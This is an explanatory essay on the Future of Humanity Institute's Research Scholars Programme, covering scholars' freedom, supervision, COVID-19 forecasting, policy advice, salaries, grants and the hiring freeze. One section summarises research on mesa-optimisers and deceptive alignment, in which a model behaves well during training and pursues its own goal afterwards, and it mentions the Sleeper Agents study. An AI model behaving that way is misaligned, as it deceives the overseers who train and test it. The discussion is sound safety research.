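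Scholars had nearly complete freedom to choose their topics. The Future of Humanity Institute accepted research in any of its areas and on some other subjects, provided the research was driven by macrostrategy. One scholar was working on AI limited to a few tasks that could still transform the world, on possible routes to more general AI, and on atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. Another was studying how AI might affect human autonomy.

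Scholars were equally free to choose their methods. No department expected them to use its techniques, and no examiner would judge the result. Those who wanted to publish still had to meet journals' standards.

FHI counted papers and reports as research, but also clearing up a confusion or writing a good summary of a neglected area. Scholars could also build software, design a curriculum or set up an institution. FHI came closest to requiring a product in the second year, when it wanted the major project to produce something "tangibly useful".

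Scholars largely decided how to divide their time between research, study, practical work, and planning and reflection. One scholar travelled to the US every few weeks in some quarters, and in others mostly walked in Christ Church Meadow, thought, and drew on whiteboards. The main limits were the requirements to do some research, live in the UK and attend the office. One scholar also felt that talks, seminars and other sessions took up too much of the week and made them less productive, especially in the first year.

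### What scholars said in 2020

The main evidence of how scholars experienced this freedom is *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a collection of comments compiled by Hadshar, the programme's manager. She chose which questions to leave out, lightly edited some answers, and published the collection when FHI was looking for new applicants, all of which probably made the picture more favourable. About eight scholars are missing from it, and nobody knows what they would have said. But she included plenty of complaints, which are more convincing because she managed the programme.

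When Hadshar asked scholars what they liked most, one answered, "Definitely the near-total freedom." Another liked having time to work out what they wanted to do and then do it. A third said the programme was so open-ended that they were personally committed to every project they spent time on. One scholar doubted that any other job would let them spend so much time on their own research.

She also printed six answers to a question about problems, four of which were about a lack of structure, oversight or management. One scholar said they had to experiment to find a management arrangement that worked. Another warned newcomers to expect little guidance.

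The most detailed answer came from the scholar who found no test at FHI as certain as a mathematical proof. They had expected to cope well because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision. They later realised how much support they had had with the thesis. Their supervisor had suggested the theorem to prove, so they knew the goal, and they had years of experience and a group of fellow mathematicians to help them judge their work and choose between directions.

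At FHI, scholars could use any method from any discipline, but they often had too little experience or guidance to tell whether a paper they had found was good, whether they were progressing at a reasonable pace, or whether they should try something else. Someone who has spent a month on whether AI will weaken human autonomy may not know whether they are stuck, whereas a mathematician stuck for a month at least knows that the theorem remains unproved.

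FHI had tried to select people who would not freeze when they had too many options. Some of them struggled anyway, which suggests that the difficulty came at least partly from the work itself, though FHI may also have been poor at identifying such people.

Independence also meant that few people relied on a scholar's work. Two scholars missed working in a team, one of them because their team had shared a goal. Another found that they gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in the previous two years, when they had worked for an effective altruism organisation. This scholar concluded that scholars had to be strongly self-motivated to seek out people beyond FHI, because the programme gave them few incentives to do so.

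### What FHI chose to show

Scholars evidently used their freedom to choose the form of their work. On its recruitment page, the Future of Humanity Institute listed work by scholars that it was proud of. The list includes fifteen pieces of writing, only five of them journal articles. The rest include preprints, posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a magazine article, a guide to writing about the social impact of machine-learning research, and evidence for a parliamentary inquiry.

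Scholars also ran or helped to run the European Summer Program in Rationality, a summer school on AI alignment, a school in applied category theory (a branch of mathematics), and seminars on AI ethics for an Oxford student society. Some of these programmes attracted independent funding. Scholars also mentored fellows on FHI's Summer Research Fellowship. One of the scholars' software projects was Foretold.io, a free forecasting platform where people could enter a full probability distribution. For example, a forecaster could say that a vaccine would most likely arrive in 18 months but had a small chance of taking five years.

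The list cannot show what an average scholar produced. FHI called it deliberately incomplete, chose items partly to illustrate different types of success, and said that it favoured public work over a significant amount that was not public. Scholars who wrote nothing, or whose best work was confidential advice, would not appear on it. The projects described below have the same bias, because FHI selected them as successes.

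### The COVID-19 work

In early 2020 Jan Kulveit was working at FHI on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with AI systems' goals. He left that work for a full year because of the pandemic. He says on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as Jan K, that he expected epidemic modellers to concentrate on prestigious clients such as the American and British health authorities and to neglect developing countries. He also expected many forecasts to be useless for making decisions. A minister deciding whether to close schools needs a prediction for each choice, but a forecast often gives only one, which already includes a guess about what she will do.

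Kulveit spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act. He then recruited colleagues from FHI and friends in the Czech effective altruism community, and started EpidemicForecasting.org. The website showed estimates of how many people were actually infected in most countries and what might happen under no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. The team took skilled forecasters' judgements about a few countries, extended them to other countries with simple models, and fed the results into a large epidemic model.

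Sandberg reports that the project reached 10,000 users a day. The team soon had more requests than it could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group at the Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, but turned down the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It also advised a vaccine manufacturer on where infections would be high enough for a trial to give quick results. Kulveit thinks this advice did little good because so many places had high infection rates.

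The work raised the question of which restrictions reduced transmission. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) studied this in 34 European countries and seven others between 22 January and 30 May 2020, stopping earlier in any country that lifted a restriction. Two authors separately researched when each country introduced each measure, and contractors then entered the dates again as a check.

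The study estimated the effect of each measure on R, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The model worked backwards from reported cases and deaths to the number of new infections each day, and from their growth to R. It then related R to the measures in force:

R = R₀ × e^(−α₁x₁) × e^(−α₂x₂) × …

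R₀ is a country's value of R without any measures. x₁ is 1 on days when the first measure is in force and 0 otherwise. α₁ is that measure's strength, which could vary somewhat between countries in the model. If α₁ is 0.545, for example, the measure multiplies R by 0.58, a cut of 42 per cent.

Researchers could separate the effects of most measures because governments introduced them at different times and in different orders. For an average pair of measures, the data contained 504 days, added up across countries, on which one was in force without the other. Nearly every country closed its schools and universities at about the same time, so the study reported a joint effect for those two measures.

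| Measure | Estimated cut in R | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
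| Stay-at-home order on top of all the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

A negative number means that R rose. The intervals are wide partly because they allow for differences between countries.

The average R₀ was 3.3. Closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would have brought it down to about 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or 0.97. So some countries might have been able to stop the epidemic from growing without ordering people to stay at home, though 0.97 is barely below 1, the threshold for growth.

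Brauner and colleagues reran the analysis under 206 different sets of assumptions. The effect of closing schools and universities stayed above 35 per cent in 96 per cent of them, and the effect of a stay-at-home order stayed below 17.5 per cent, also in 96 per cent. These checks cannot rule out every other explanation, since people may have become more careful on their own, and closing schools may have worked partly by frightening parents. The researchers also could not predict from their results what would happen when schools reopened with smaller classes.

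FHI says that at least one scholar was an author of the study but doesn't say which one. It was very probably Kulveit, the senior author. He advised the Czech government on COVID-19, which FHI says scholars did, and he is the only author who listed FHI as his sole affiliation. *FHI paper published in Science* describes the study's lead and senior authors more loosely, as employees and affiliates of the institute.

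Other scholars helped with the wider effort. Kulveit thanks Ozzie Gooen and Lukas Finnveden. The Future of Humanity Institute named Gooen among the scholars leaving in autumn 2020. Finnveden also co-wrote *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), which studied Europe's second wave, though he may no longer have been a scholar when it came out.

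The *Science* study did not need a post with this much freedom, since academics in ordinary posts outside epidemiology departments could also change subject in an emergency. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021), most of them in a management and economics department at ETH Zurich, used a similar kind of model in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* to study seven measures in 20 countries. They had a preprint out by April 2020, and Brauner and colleagues cite it as also finding that stay-at-home orders added little. Wibbens, Koo and McGahan (2020), in *Which COVID policies are most effective?*, analysed eleven types of policy from the business school INSEAD and the University of Toronto.

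Scholars could also do practical work. Kulveit's team built a database of government measures, then dropped it after learning that Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government had already built one with 100 volunteers. The programme's freedom probably mattered more for the rest of Kulveit's project. He could begin within weeks, lead it himself and spend months working on a website and with clients, without having to explain to a supervisor or grant committee why he had set aside his work on AI.

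His freedom did not extend to work that needed the approval of other institutions, such as journals. Kulveit and Leech say in *How we failed* that peer reviewers objected to numbers from skilled forecasters as unrigorous. An early version of the study also included a survey with questions such as how two weeks without bars compared with two months of compulsory masks. The team used the answers to weigh the benefits of each restriction against the burden it put on the public, which is what a government would most want to know. That version was hard to publish, so the team removed the cost-benefit analysis. It could have published the analysis in a lesser journal, but thought fewer people would notice it there.

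Money was another obstacle. In mid-2020 the team secured funding for a model that might have warned of new waves about three months ahead, but Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let it hire forecasters in time. Kulveit and Leech acknowledge a conflict of interest here, and nobody can know how good the forecasts would have been. FHI's salary was not enough for a project of this size, and the earlier work had been funded by a private donor, Tim Telleen-Lawton, and BERI, a charity that helps university researchers.

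### Risks from learned optimisation

The second project was pure theory. In machine learning, developers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until it scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the finished model pursues a goal of its own that differs from the score.

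They called a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for the ones that best meet an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for settings that make a model score well. It may sometimes find a model that is also an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

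In one of their examples, a programmer trains a model to navigate mazes and rewards it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so a model whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things will behave identically and get the same reward. If the programmer then puts them in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first model will go to a door and the second will go to a red object. The second model still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the wrong place.

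The paper divides the problem of giving AI the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a score that captures what people want, and inner alignment means making sure the model's own goal matches that score. The programmer in the example might have solved outer alignment by rewarding the model for reaching doors, and still failed at inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about what they called deceptive alignment. Suppose the model whose goal is red things understands that it is in training, and that the algorithm will change it if it ignores the doors. It then has a reason to go to doors until training ends and pursue red things afterwards, so testing its behaviour during training would not reveal the problem.

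In a 2021 interview with Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that training rewards a model only for what it has already done, so it is unclear why a model would come to care about what happens later. The objection seems to me good in substance.

 

Hubinger answered that if a model trained to collect red things discovers that future rounds contain more of them, its goal will probably include those too, because training gave it no reason to learn the extra distinction needed to exclude them. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and said the question was wide open.

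The basic idea was older than the paper, which added definitions, a vocabulary and a long analysis of when the problem was likely to arise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the research, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had raised similar concerns earlier.

By 2021 Hubinger was still fairly confident that advanced models would carry out some kind of search, but less sure that they would have a single coherent objective, as the paper had assumed. He also said that nobody had yet seen an example of deceptive alignment. Later researchers began to test parts of the argument. *MISR* (2024), a study of how leading AI models reason about themselves, cites the paper alongside *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and others deliberately trained language models to deceive and found that the deception survived safety training.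 That result supports the worry that deception would be hard to remove, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

Chris van Merwijk, the second author, is the only one the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) names as a scholar. He finished in autumn 2020, so he was probably on the programme when the paper came out in June 2019, and FHI lists it among work that scholars did there. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of two other authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, during a discussion at FHI in January 2018. The programme had not yet begun, so they did not need to be scholars to join discussions there.

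The paper had a lead author from outside the programme and support from MIRI, so some version of it would probably have appeared anyway. The freedom may still have mattered to van Merwijk. The paper has few proofs and no experiments, and much of it defines new terms. A doctoral student in machine learning might have had trouble persuading a supervisor that working on it was a good use of several months.

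### Advice to governments

FHI's most striking policy claim is that scholars advised the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. It also says that the Mexican Senate was among the audiences that invited scholars to speak. Hadshar repeats the claim about the strategy, but neither she nor FHI names the scholars, dates the advice or explains what they recommended. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the advice changed the strategy, or whether someone in an ordinary post could have given it.

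Kulveit says he helped the Czech government design a new contact-tracing system in March 2020. He and his colleagues were later, by his account, key members of a small committee that designed PES, a system that automatically tightened or loosened restrictions according to measures of risk. From March to June 2021 he helped run a scientific advisory group that guided the government's response. He estimates that he spent between the high tens and low hundreds of hours in meetings with members of the government.

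This is his own account, and confidentiality prevents him from giving many details. It is also unclear whether he was still a scholar in 2021. But the work illustrates the value of letting scholars choose what form their output took and how they spent their time. A junior academic who spent a hundred hours in confidential meetings would have little to show a hiring committee, whereas FHI counted advising governments as a proper use of a scholar's time. Senior academics risk less by doing such work, and many advise governments from ordinary university posts.

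Cassidy Nelson's work on British biosecurity is better documented, and she was certainly a scholar until autumn 2020. In 2019 she was the first of fifteen authors on a submission of evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into the government's approach to infectious diseases and biological weapons. FHI's *Archived Papers* also includes a 2020 proposal by Nelson and Gregory Lewis for a national institute for biological security. Sandberg lists both among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament invited to present.

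Nelson needed expertise and access more than unusual freedom. Any academic can send evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, and Sandberg's list of invited speakers also includes Ord and Dafoe, who were not on the programme. Working beside FHI's biosecurity researchers may have been the more useful part of the post for Nelson.

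## Supervision, advice and peer support

A doctoral student usually has a supervisor who helps choose the topic, reads drafts, notices when the work has stalled, introduces the student to other researchers and advises on when the thesis is ready. FHI divided this job among the programme's director and manager, a personal advisor, project supervisors, a board the scholar picked, and the other scholars. None of them had to approve a scholar's work before the scholar moved on to something else.

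### Who did what

Senior scholars reported to the director, Cotton-Barratt, and to the project manager. In its 2019 job description, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said the scholars would manage their own research "within the guidelines" these two provided, and decide which activities mattered most for their own development. On paper, then, the director and manager could require scholars to change the direction of their research. FHI did not publish the guidelines or any case in which either of them used this power.

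Each scholar met a personal advisor every two weeks to discuss plans and get feedback and support. The Future of Humanity Institute did not say who the advisors were or whether they had to know the scholar's subject. A project supervisor oversaw one piece of work. Hadshar wrote that scholars would by default have "something like a project supervisor" for project cycles and for the major project. Project supervision was the closest the programme came to a doctoral supervisor's guidance on content, but during the cycles it lasted six weeks at a time.

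Every quarter, scholars reviewed their work as a whole with the help of an advisory board they chose themselves, whereas a university normally appoints the people who assess a doctoral student. Someone working on laboratory regulation could pick a biologist and a lawyer, and get a range of expertise that few supervisors have. They could also pick people who were unlikely to be harsh. FHI did not say whether a bad review had any consequences, though scholars would presumably listen to people whose advice they had asked for.

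Scholars set their own goals, and several people commented on the quality of the resulting work. Only scholars who submitted work to a journal or another outside body risked having it rejected.

The other scholars provided much of the remaining support. Scholars had a work-in-progress seminar every two weeks, a weekly check-in, and any reading groups and discussions they organised themselves. Doctoral students on FHI's scholarships added to the group. FHI also offered coaching and other outside help.

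### Two years on paper

By 2021 the programme had the following parts. The totals ignore holidays.

| Part | How often | Most in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with personal advisor | Every two weeks | About 52 |
| Review with advisory board | Every quarter | 8 |
| Project cycle of six weeks (optional) | Up to four a year | 8 |
| Work-in-progress seminar | Every two weeks | About 52 |
| Programme check-in | Every week | About 104 |
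| Major project of three to six months | Once, in the second year | 1 |

A biologist who could not choose between disease surveillance and the regulation of dangerous experiments might spend her first cycle comparing how quickly countries had detected past outbreaks. In the second, she could study how governments license risky laboratories. At the next quarterly review, her board might point out that she had enjoyed the first project but had more to contribute to the second. Four cycles would take 24 of the year's 52 weeks, leaving 28 for reading, courses, travel, holidays and unsupervised work.

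A scholar might spend five months of her second year drafting a licensing scheme and discussing it with officials. If she also did four more cycles, she would have about six weeks left, or two weeks if her major project took six months, so hardly anyone can have done everything on the list. FHI thought people typically needed less structure as the programme went on, which fits with doing one long project instead of several short ones.

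Although the seminars were frequent, each scholar would present their own work for feedback only about once every nine months, because there were nineteen scholars and one speaker per session. At the other sessions, they would comment on other people's work.

### Which parts came first

FHI planned from the beginning to have a project manager for the programme, and in mid-2018 the EA Newsletter, a digest of news from effective altruist organisations, reported that FHI would soon advertise project management roles. The foundation Good Ventures, describing a grant made that year, called the programme an "education and training program". Cotton-Barratt's advertising for the first round promised mentorship to help scholars develop judgement about what to work on. By January 2019 FHI was offering doctoral applicants access to seminars and working groups run under the programme. None of these descriptions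 mentions project cycles, advisory boards or personal advisors, but most were too short to include such detail.

The cycles, the major project, the quarterly reviews and the boards appear in Hadshar's account of August 2020, when the first intake had almost finished. One scholar had already described how their board had helped them, so the boards had been running for at least a short time.

Hadshar did not list a personal advisor among the sources of support. She wrote in haste and did not claim that her list was complete, so scholars may already have had advisors, but FHI may well have added them between then and 2021. FHI said it kept adapting the programme in consultation with scholars, several of whom had complained in 2020 about a lack of oversight. If the advisors were new, the scholars who complained had less supervision than the final version of the programme offered.

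### What scholars thought of the support

One scholar found their board helpful and said it had guided their personal growth, choice of projects and longer-term planning. This is the only detailed comment on a board in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, so it is hard to know how typical it was. The same scholar called the organisers "hugely supportive".

In its call for applicants that summer, the Future of Humanity Institute promised "significant training and support elements". The scholars who complained of too little guidance could still have been right if help was available mainly to people who sought it out. One scholar said the leadership provided some support, but that it was to some extent up to each person to create a structure that worked. FHI encouraged this and expected scholars to set up their own arrangements and adjust the existing ones. But people who struggle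 with a lack of structure are often poorly placed to design one.

Some scholars lacked help with the content of their research. The former mathematician who could not tell whether a paper was good needed someone who knew the field. An advisor who discussed plans every two weeks might have noticed the difficulty without being able to solve it. The philosopher and the other specialist who wanted senior people in their subjects had the same problem.

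Other scholars could not fully make up for this. One scholar called the programme "very young" and often felt a gap in age or research experience with some of the group. Another, who wrote code and blog posts and organised projects, found their work rather separate from most of what FHI did, though they did not know of any group much closer to it.

Scholars who did part of a supervisor's job for each other also had less time for their own research. Besides the scholar who thought there were too many talks and seminars, another found it hard to protect time for projects because there were always interesting conversations, reading groups and documents that needed feedback.

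Scholars were more consistently positive about personal support. One was surprised by how openly people talked about their motivations and mental states, having seen nothing like it in the corporate world. Another said people had really supported them in taking time to improve their physical and mental health. A third felt the programme had helped them much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or altruistic impact, and found this somewhat ironic. FHI wanted scholars to look after themselves, but had set up the programme to make them better at choosing valuable work.

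### Mentoring on the Summer Research Fellowship

Scholars could practise supervising others on FHI's Summer Research Fellowship. It grew out of a fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism no longer wanted to run, which had eleven fellows in 2019. FHI first advertised six to twelve places in Oxford, according to Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020). The pandemic then forced the fellowship online, which made room for more people. Hadshar and Eliana Lorch, who organised it, interviewed about 50 of roughly 300 applicants and took 27, ranging from undergraduates to postdocs. The fellowship lasted six weeks, from mid-July to late August, and nearly half of the fellows worked on AI governance.

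At most, only some of the mentors were researchers from the programme, although the Future of Humanity Institute described them that way. Hadshar and Lorch found 18 mentors at six organisations, including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, for 24 of the fellows. They did not say how many of the 18 were scholars.

At the end, the organisers asked fellows to rate each part of the fellowship, and scored the answers from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable):

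| Part of the fellowship | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mentoring, roughly once a week | 1.73 |
| Introductions, mainly to FHI researchers | 1.67 |
| Weekly conversation with another fellow | 1.44 |
| Conversations with the organisers | 1.38 |
| FHI's regular talks and seminars | 1.29 |
| Talks arranged for the fellows | 1.08 |
| Small check-in groups | 0.81 |
| Weekly written check-in | 0.74 |
| Default online office | 0.06 |

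The four highest scores went to one-to-one conversations. Fellows may have been reluctant to mark down a person who had given them time, and the organisers admitted that they had not thought about how to encourage negative feedback, for instance by making it anonymous. Still, mentoring scored much higher than the check-in groups, which fits the complaint from the scholar who had too many seminars.

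Eight fellows said a mentor who knew more about their subject could have helped them more, though most of the eight were very happy with the mentor they had. Hadshar and Lorch concluded that subject expertise was nice to have but not strictly necessary. That is plausible for a short first project, where a general researcher can spot a vague question or suggest whom to talk to, but less so for someone who spends two years on a subject and soon knows more about it than the mentor does. The conclusion supports giving scholars a personal advisor from any field, but they would also need specialists.

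The organisers also thought six weeks was a little too short for a research project, especially since fellows had to adjust to a new environment. FHI's project cycles also lasted six weeks, but a scholar already working there would lose less time at the start and could carry on after the cycle ended, so the limit probably did less harm. When the organisers asked fellows how much of the fellowship's value had come from each week, the average for every week was between 14 and 17 per cent. Fellows were apparently still getting about as much out of the sixth week as the first.

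The organisers guessed that mentoring took the 18 mentors about 170 hours altogether, or seven hours per fellow. At the same weekly rate, mentoring nineteen scholars would take around 1,200 hours a year, about two-thirds of a full-time job. An institute of around 40 people could have spared that time, so if scholars on the programme lacked guidance, it was more likely because too few people had the right knowledge or were willing to manage them closely.

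Fifteen of the 27 fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health, and the organisers judged three of these cases significant. Four fellows said the fellowship had contributed to their difficulties, two of them because the commitments were open-ended and the path to success was unclear. Thirteen said the fellowship had supported them in their difficulties, mostly through conversations. The pandemic makes these numbers hard to interpret. But scholars faced the same kind of uncertainty about their work for two years, which is a good reason to give them someone to talk to regularly, even if that person knows little about their research.

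Fellows rated the summer 8.6 out of 10 on average, compared with what they would otherwise have done. But many had few alternatives that year, and Hadshar and Lorch had no comparison group. They thought the fellowship had clearly done more good than harm but was not clearly an outstanding success. FHI did not run it in 2021, so scholars could not mentor on it for at least that year, although FHI's recruitment page still listed it as an attraction of the programme.

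### The office and what replaced it

FHI expected scholars to get more from the environment than from the programme's formal structure. It expected the environment to offer a culture of open disagreement, kindness to people in difficulty, a well-equipped office, and contact with other researchers. Staff from the three other organisations in the building could join scholars at the daily lunches.

Sandberg recalls that just before the pandemic, staff had put desks in every conceivable space, people stood through research meetings, and he often failed to reach his own office in the morning because someone drew him into a conversation. Scholars also valued conversations with colleagues. One said these gave them ideas for projects and ways to improve the ones they had, and another praised the "amazing lunch conversations".

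This is decent evidence that the environment was valuable, but not that it mattered more than the structure. When asked about problems, the same scholars mostly complained of too little structure. FHI also counted introductions, retreats and work-in-progress sessions as part of the environment, and someone has to organise these. Chance meetings favour people confident enough to join a conversation. One scholar spent some quarters "not talking to too many people", perhaps happily, but someone less happy in that position would depend on arranged meetings.

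The programme kept most of its structure during the pandemic because advisors, boards and seminars could meet by video, but people no longer ran into each other over lunch or at a whiteboard. The first intake had spent about 17 months in Oxford by the lockdown of March 2020. The second had probably spent a year there at most, since FHI had planned to interview its candidates in March 2019. When FHI updated its recruitment page in 2021, it was still offering lunches only "once the office is open". Anyone who joined that spring probably started with video calls and no existing friendships at the institute.

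FHI published no comparison of scholars' experiences before and after the move. The scholars who answered Hadshar's questions in the summer of 2020 were still warm about the community, but they had formed their friendships in person and were mostly describing their whole time there.

The summer fellowship gives a better idea of how newcomers fared. Hadshar and Lorch had feared that it might be awkward and unproductive, and were surprised by how friendly it became. The median fellow met six more people who had thought about the long-term future for longer than they had and whom they could comfortably ask for advice. The organisers had arranged about 80 introductions to make this happen. Their attempt to imitate an office online was much less successful, and got in the way of fellows who were trying to create something better. The fellows' group chat worked for coordination but led to few research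 discussions.

Hadshar and Lorch still thought that meeting in person would have been better in many ways, particularly for culture and networking. They also saw proportionally fewer clear successes than at the same point after the 2019 fellowship. That could easily be luck, since there were so few people in either year, or a result of having more fellows for each organiser.

FHI's view of its environment is quite believable for scholars who worked in its crowded office in 2019. For those who arrived later, the arranged meetings probably mattered more, because little else brought them into contact with senior researchers. The environment also depended on who worked there. Sandberg says the hiring freeze eventually led the institute to lose its lead researchers and many of its junior ones, and reopening the office could not replace them.

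## A university salary, and how the programme ended

Scholars were employees of the University of Oxford. FHI chose them and donors funded them, but only the university could give them a contract. Employment gave them more security than most people have at the start of a research career. It also meant that the programme could not take anyone new once the university stopped hiring.

### Salaries and the alternatives

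Young researchers in Britain usually live on a salary, a studentship, a stipend or a personal grant. A studentship pays a student's fees and living costs during a degree. A stipend is a living allowance that comes with a fellowship or training scheme, generally without an employment contract. A personal grant funds work that the recipient has proposed, and the recipient arranges everything else, including tax and desk space.

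| Income | Visa | Duties | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Employer can sponsor a work visa | Set by the employer | Pay until the contract ends, with sick leave and a pension |
| Studentship | University can sponsor a student visa | Progress towards the degree | A fixed number of years, usually without a pension |
| Stipend | Depends on the host | Taking part in the scheme | As long as the scheme lasts, with few legal protections |
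| Personal grant | None comes with it | The work the recipient proposed | Until the money runs out |

Employees and students can also use the university's libraries and write to officials from a university address. But if the university will not renew a researcher's contract, the researcher has to leave even when a donor is willing to pay, whereas someone with a personal grant can take the money elsewhere.

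The salary suited people who needed a steady income. *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, the LessWrong post about the first round, recommended the programme to readers who had long wanted to work on a research project but worried about financial stability. The programme also suited foreigners, because the Future of Humanity Institute offered visa support and the university lent staff the cost of visa applications for themselves and their dependants. From January 2021, just before the third intake was due to start, most new arrivals from the EU needed visas too.

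But the security lasted only two years. FHI could extend a scholar's contract if it had the money, but did not promise to. Sandberg says the institute used contracts of two or three years because dismissing people at Oxford was basically impossible, and short contracts let it take a chance on people who might not work out. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30 per cent of the people it hired across the whole institute, but the rate for scholars is unknown. He also thinks short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists. They probably also favoured people without children or a mortgage.

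### Pay and duties

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2019 job description advertised the senior post as full-time, at Grade 7 on Oxford's pay scale, with a salary of £32,236 to £36,609. The lower figure confirms the date, because Grade 7 started at £32,236 in the University of Oxford's *Salary and grading structure with effect from 1 August 2018* (2018) and at £32,817 on the next year's scale.

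The advertised maximum of £36,609 is probably a misprint. No point on the 2018 scale paid that amount, but the normal maximum for Grade 7 was £39,609, which differs by one digit. The university could also award discretionary points up to £43,267, so an experienced scholar may have earned several thousand pounds more than the advertisement suggested. FHI did not publish a salary for the junior grade. If it was one grade lower, pay would have started at £28,660.

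A doctoral student on one of FHI's own scholarships received fees and at least £19,000 a year for living costs, according to Live Forever Club's *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019). Scholarships of this kind are normally tax-free, so a Research Scholar's pay advantage was smaller than it looks. Someone at the bottom of Grade 7 would have kept about £25,300 a year after income tax and National Insurance at 2018–19 rates, around £6,000 more than the student's minimum. Pension contributions would have reduced that a little.

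FHI could not simply pay more when it had more money, because new hires had to fit into Oxford's pay structure, as Ough notes. A scholar who could write software or train machine-learning models would have earned far more in industry.

On paper, senior scholars had much the same duties as other junior academics, except that FHI did not mention teaching. They had to develop research questions and methods on existential risk and AI strategy, analyse data, publish, speak at conferences and work with partner institutions. FHI also expected them to lead collaborations with other scholars, advise colleagues, help the director shape the programme's strategy and, if necessary, think of ways to raise research income.

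This description sounds much more conventional than what scholars did, which included running summer schools and building a forecasting website. Presumably FHI had to describe the post in terms a university personnel office would recognise. FHI set no target for publications, and there is no sign that it held anyone to the formal list. Still, scholars who signed such a contract depended on FHI's managers to read it generously.

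### The grants

The programme's main known funder was Open Philanthropy, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money away. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13,428,434 for FHI over three years. The programme was among the largest uses of the money, along with biosecurity and AI governance, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much the programme would get.

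Part of the award depended on whether FHI could hire people. By January 2021, when the foundation last updated the figures, it had committed $12,250,810, about 70 per cent of the maximum at the exchange rates of those years. Sandberg says the donation was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history at the time, and that much of it went unspent. He blames the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and the freezes it later imposed.

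The second award funded only the programme. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, totalling £1,298,023, to hire future scholars. It published no budget and explained the amount only as the combined judgement of the committee that reviewed the proposal.

The third was the largest of the awards meant specifically for early-career researchers. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes it as $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's "early career researcher programs", paid through the university. Open Philanthropy lists it as "Research Scholars Programs (2021)". The plural suggests the grant also covered related schemes, perhaps the doctoral scholarships or the summer fellowship.

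### What a scholar may have cost

The 2020 grants allow a rough estimate of the cost of a scholar. In the summer after Open Philanthropy announced them, the Future of Humanity Institute advertised around eight places of two years each. If the grants paid for exactly those places and nothing else did, the cost was

£1,298,023 ÷ (8 × 2) ≈ £81,000 per scholar per year.

Neither FHI nor the foundation has confirmed that assumption. The same money would come to about £65,000 a year for each of ten places, or about £108,000 for each of six. FHI might also have paid part of the cost from the 2018 award.

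If funding was £81,000 a year per scholar, the scholar would have received much less than that. The normal maximum salary for Grade 7 on the 2019 scale was £40,322. The employer's National Insurance and pension contributions would have added about £13,000, so a scholar on that salary would have cost the university roughly £53,000, and most would have cost less. That would have left at least £28,000 a year per scholar for other things, such as managers' salaries, office space, university overheads, retreats, equipment and the research trips that the Future of Humanity Institute offered to fund.

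At the same rate, the 2021 grant would have paid for about 28 scholar-years, or 14 two-year places. FHI seems to have had enough money to continue the programme on a similar scale, but it had difficulty getting permission to spend it.

### The freeze

The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring, starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. These may be the same decision, since the Faculty is part of the university, but nobody has published its text or the reasons for it. Many British universities restricted hiring that year because of the pandemic. The pandemic might explain why a freeze began, but not why it still constrained an institute with unspent donations in 2022.

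The freeze came at a bad time for the third intake, because FHI had planned its interviews for early October. Ough writes that the freeze meant no new research scholars, but also that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. Michael Aird either had an offer before the freeze or was hired while it was relaxed, and it is not known how many others joined in either way.

The fundraising freeze was not absolute either, because Open Philanthropy recommended the 2021 grant after the freeze began. Open Philanthropy may have expected the university to relent, or FHI may have negotiated an exception.

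FHI expected to open the next application round in 2021, but probably never did. The surviving version of its recruitment page still has the notice about applications opening that year. FHI's undated *Open Positions at FHI* lists the programme with only an invitation to sign up for a newsletter. Sandberg says FHI could not update its website from 2022 onwards, so later notices would not appear there. But if a round had opened in 2021, staff would almost certainly have replaced the old notice with a deadline.

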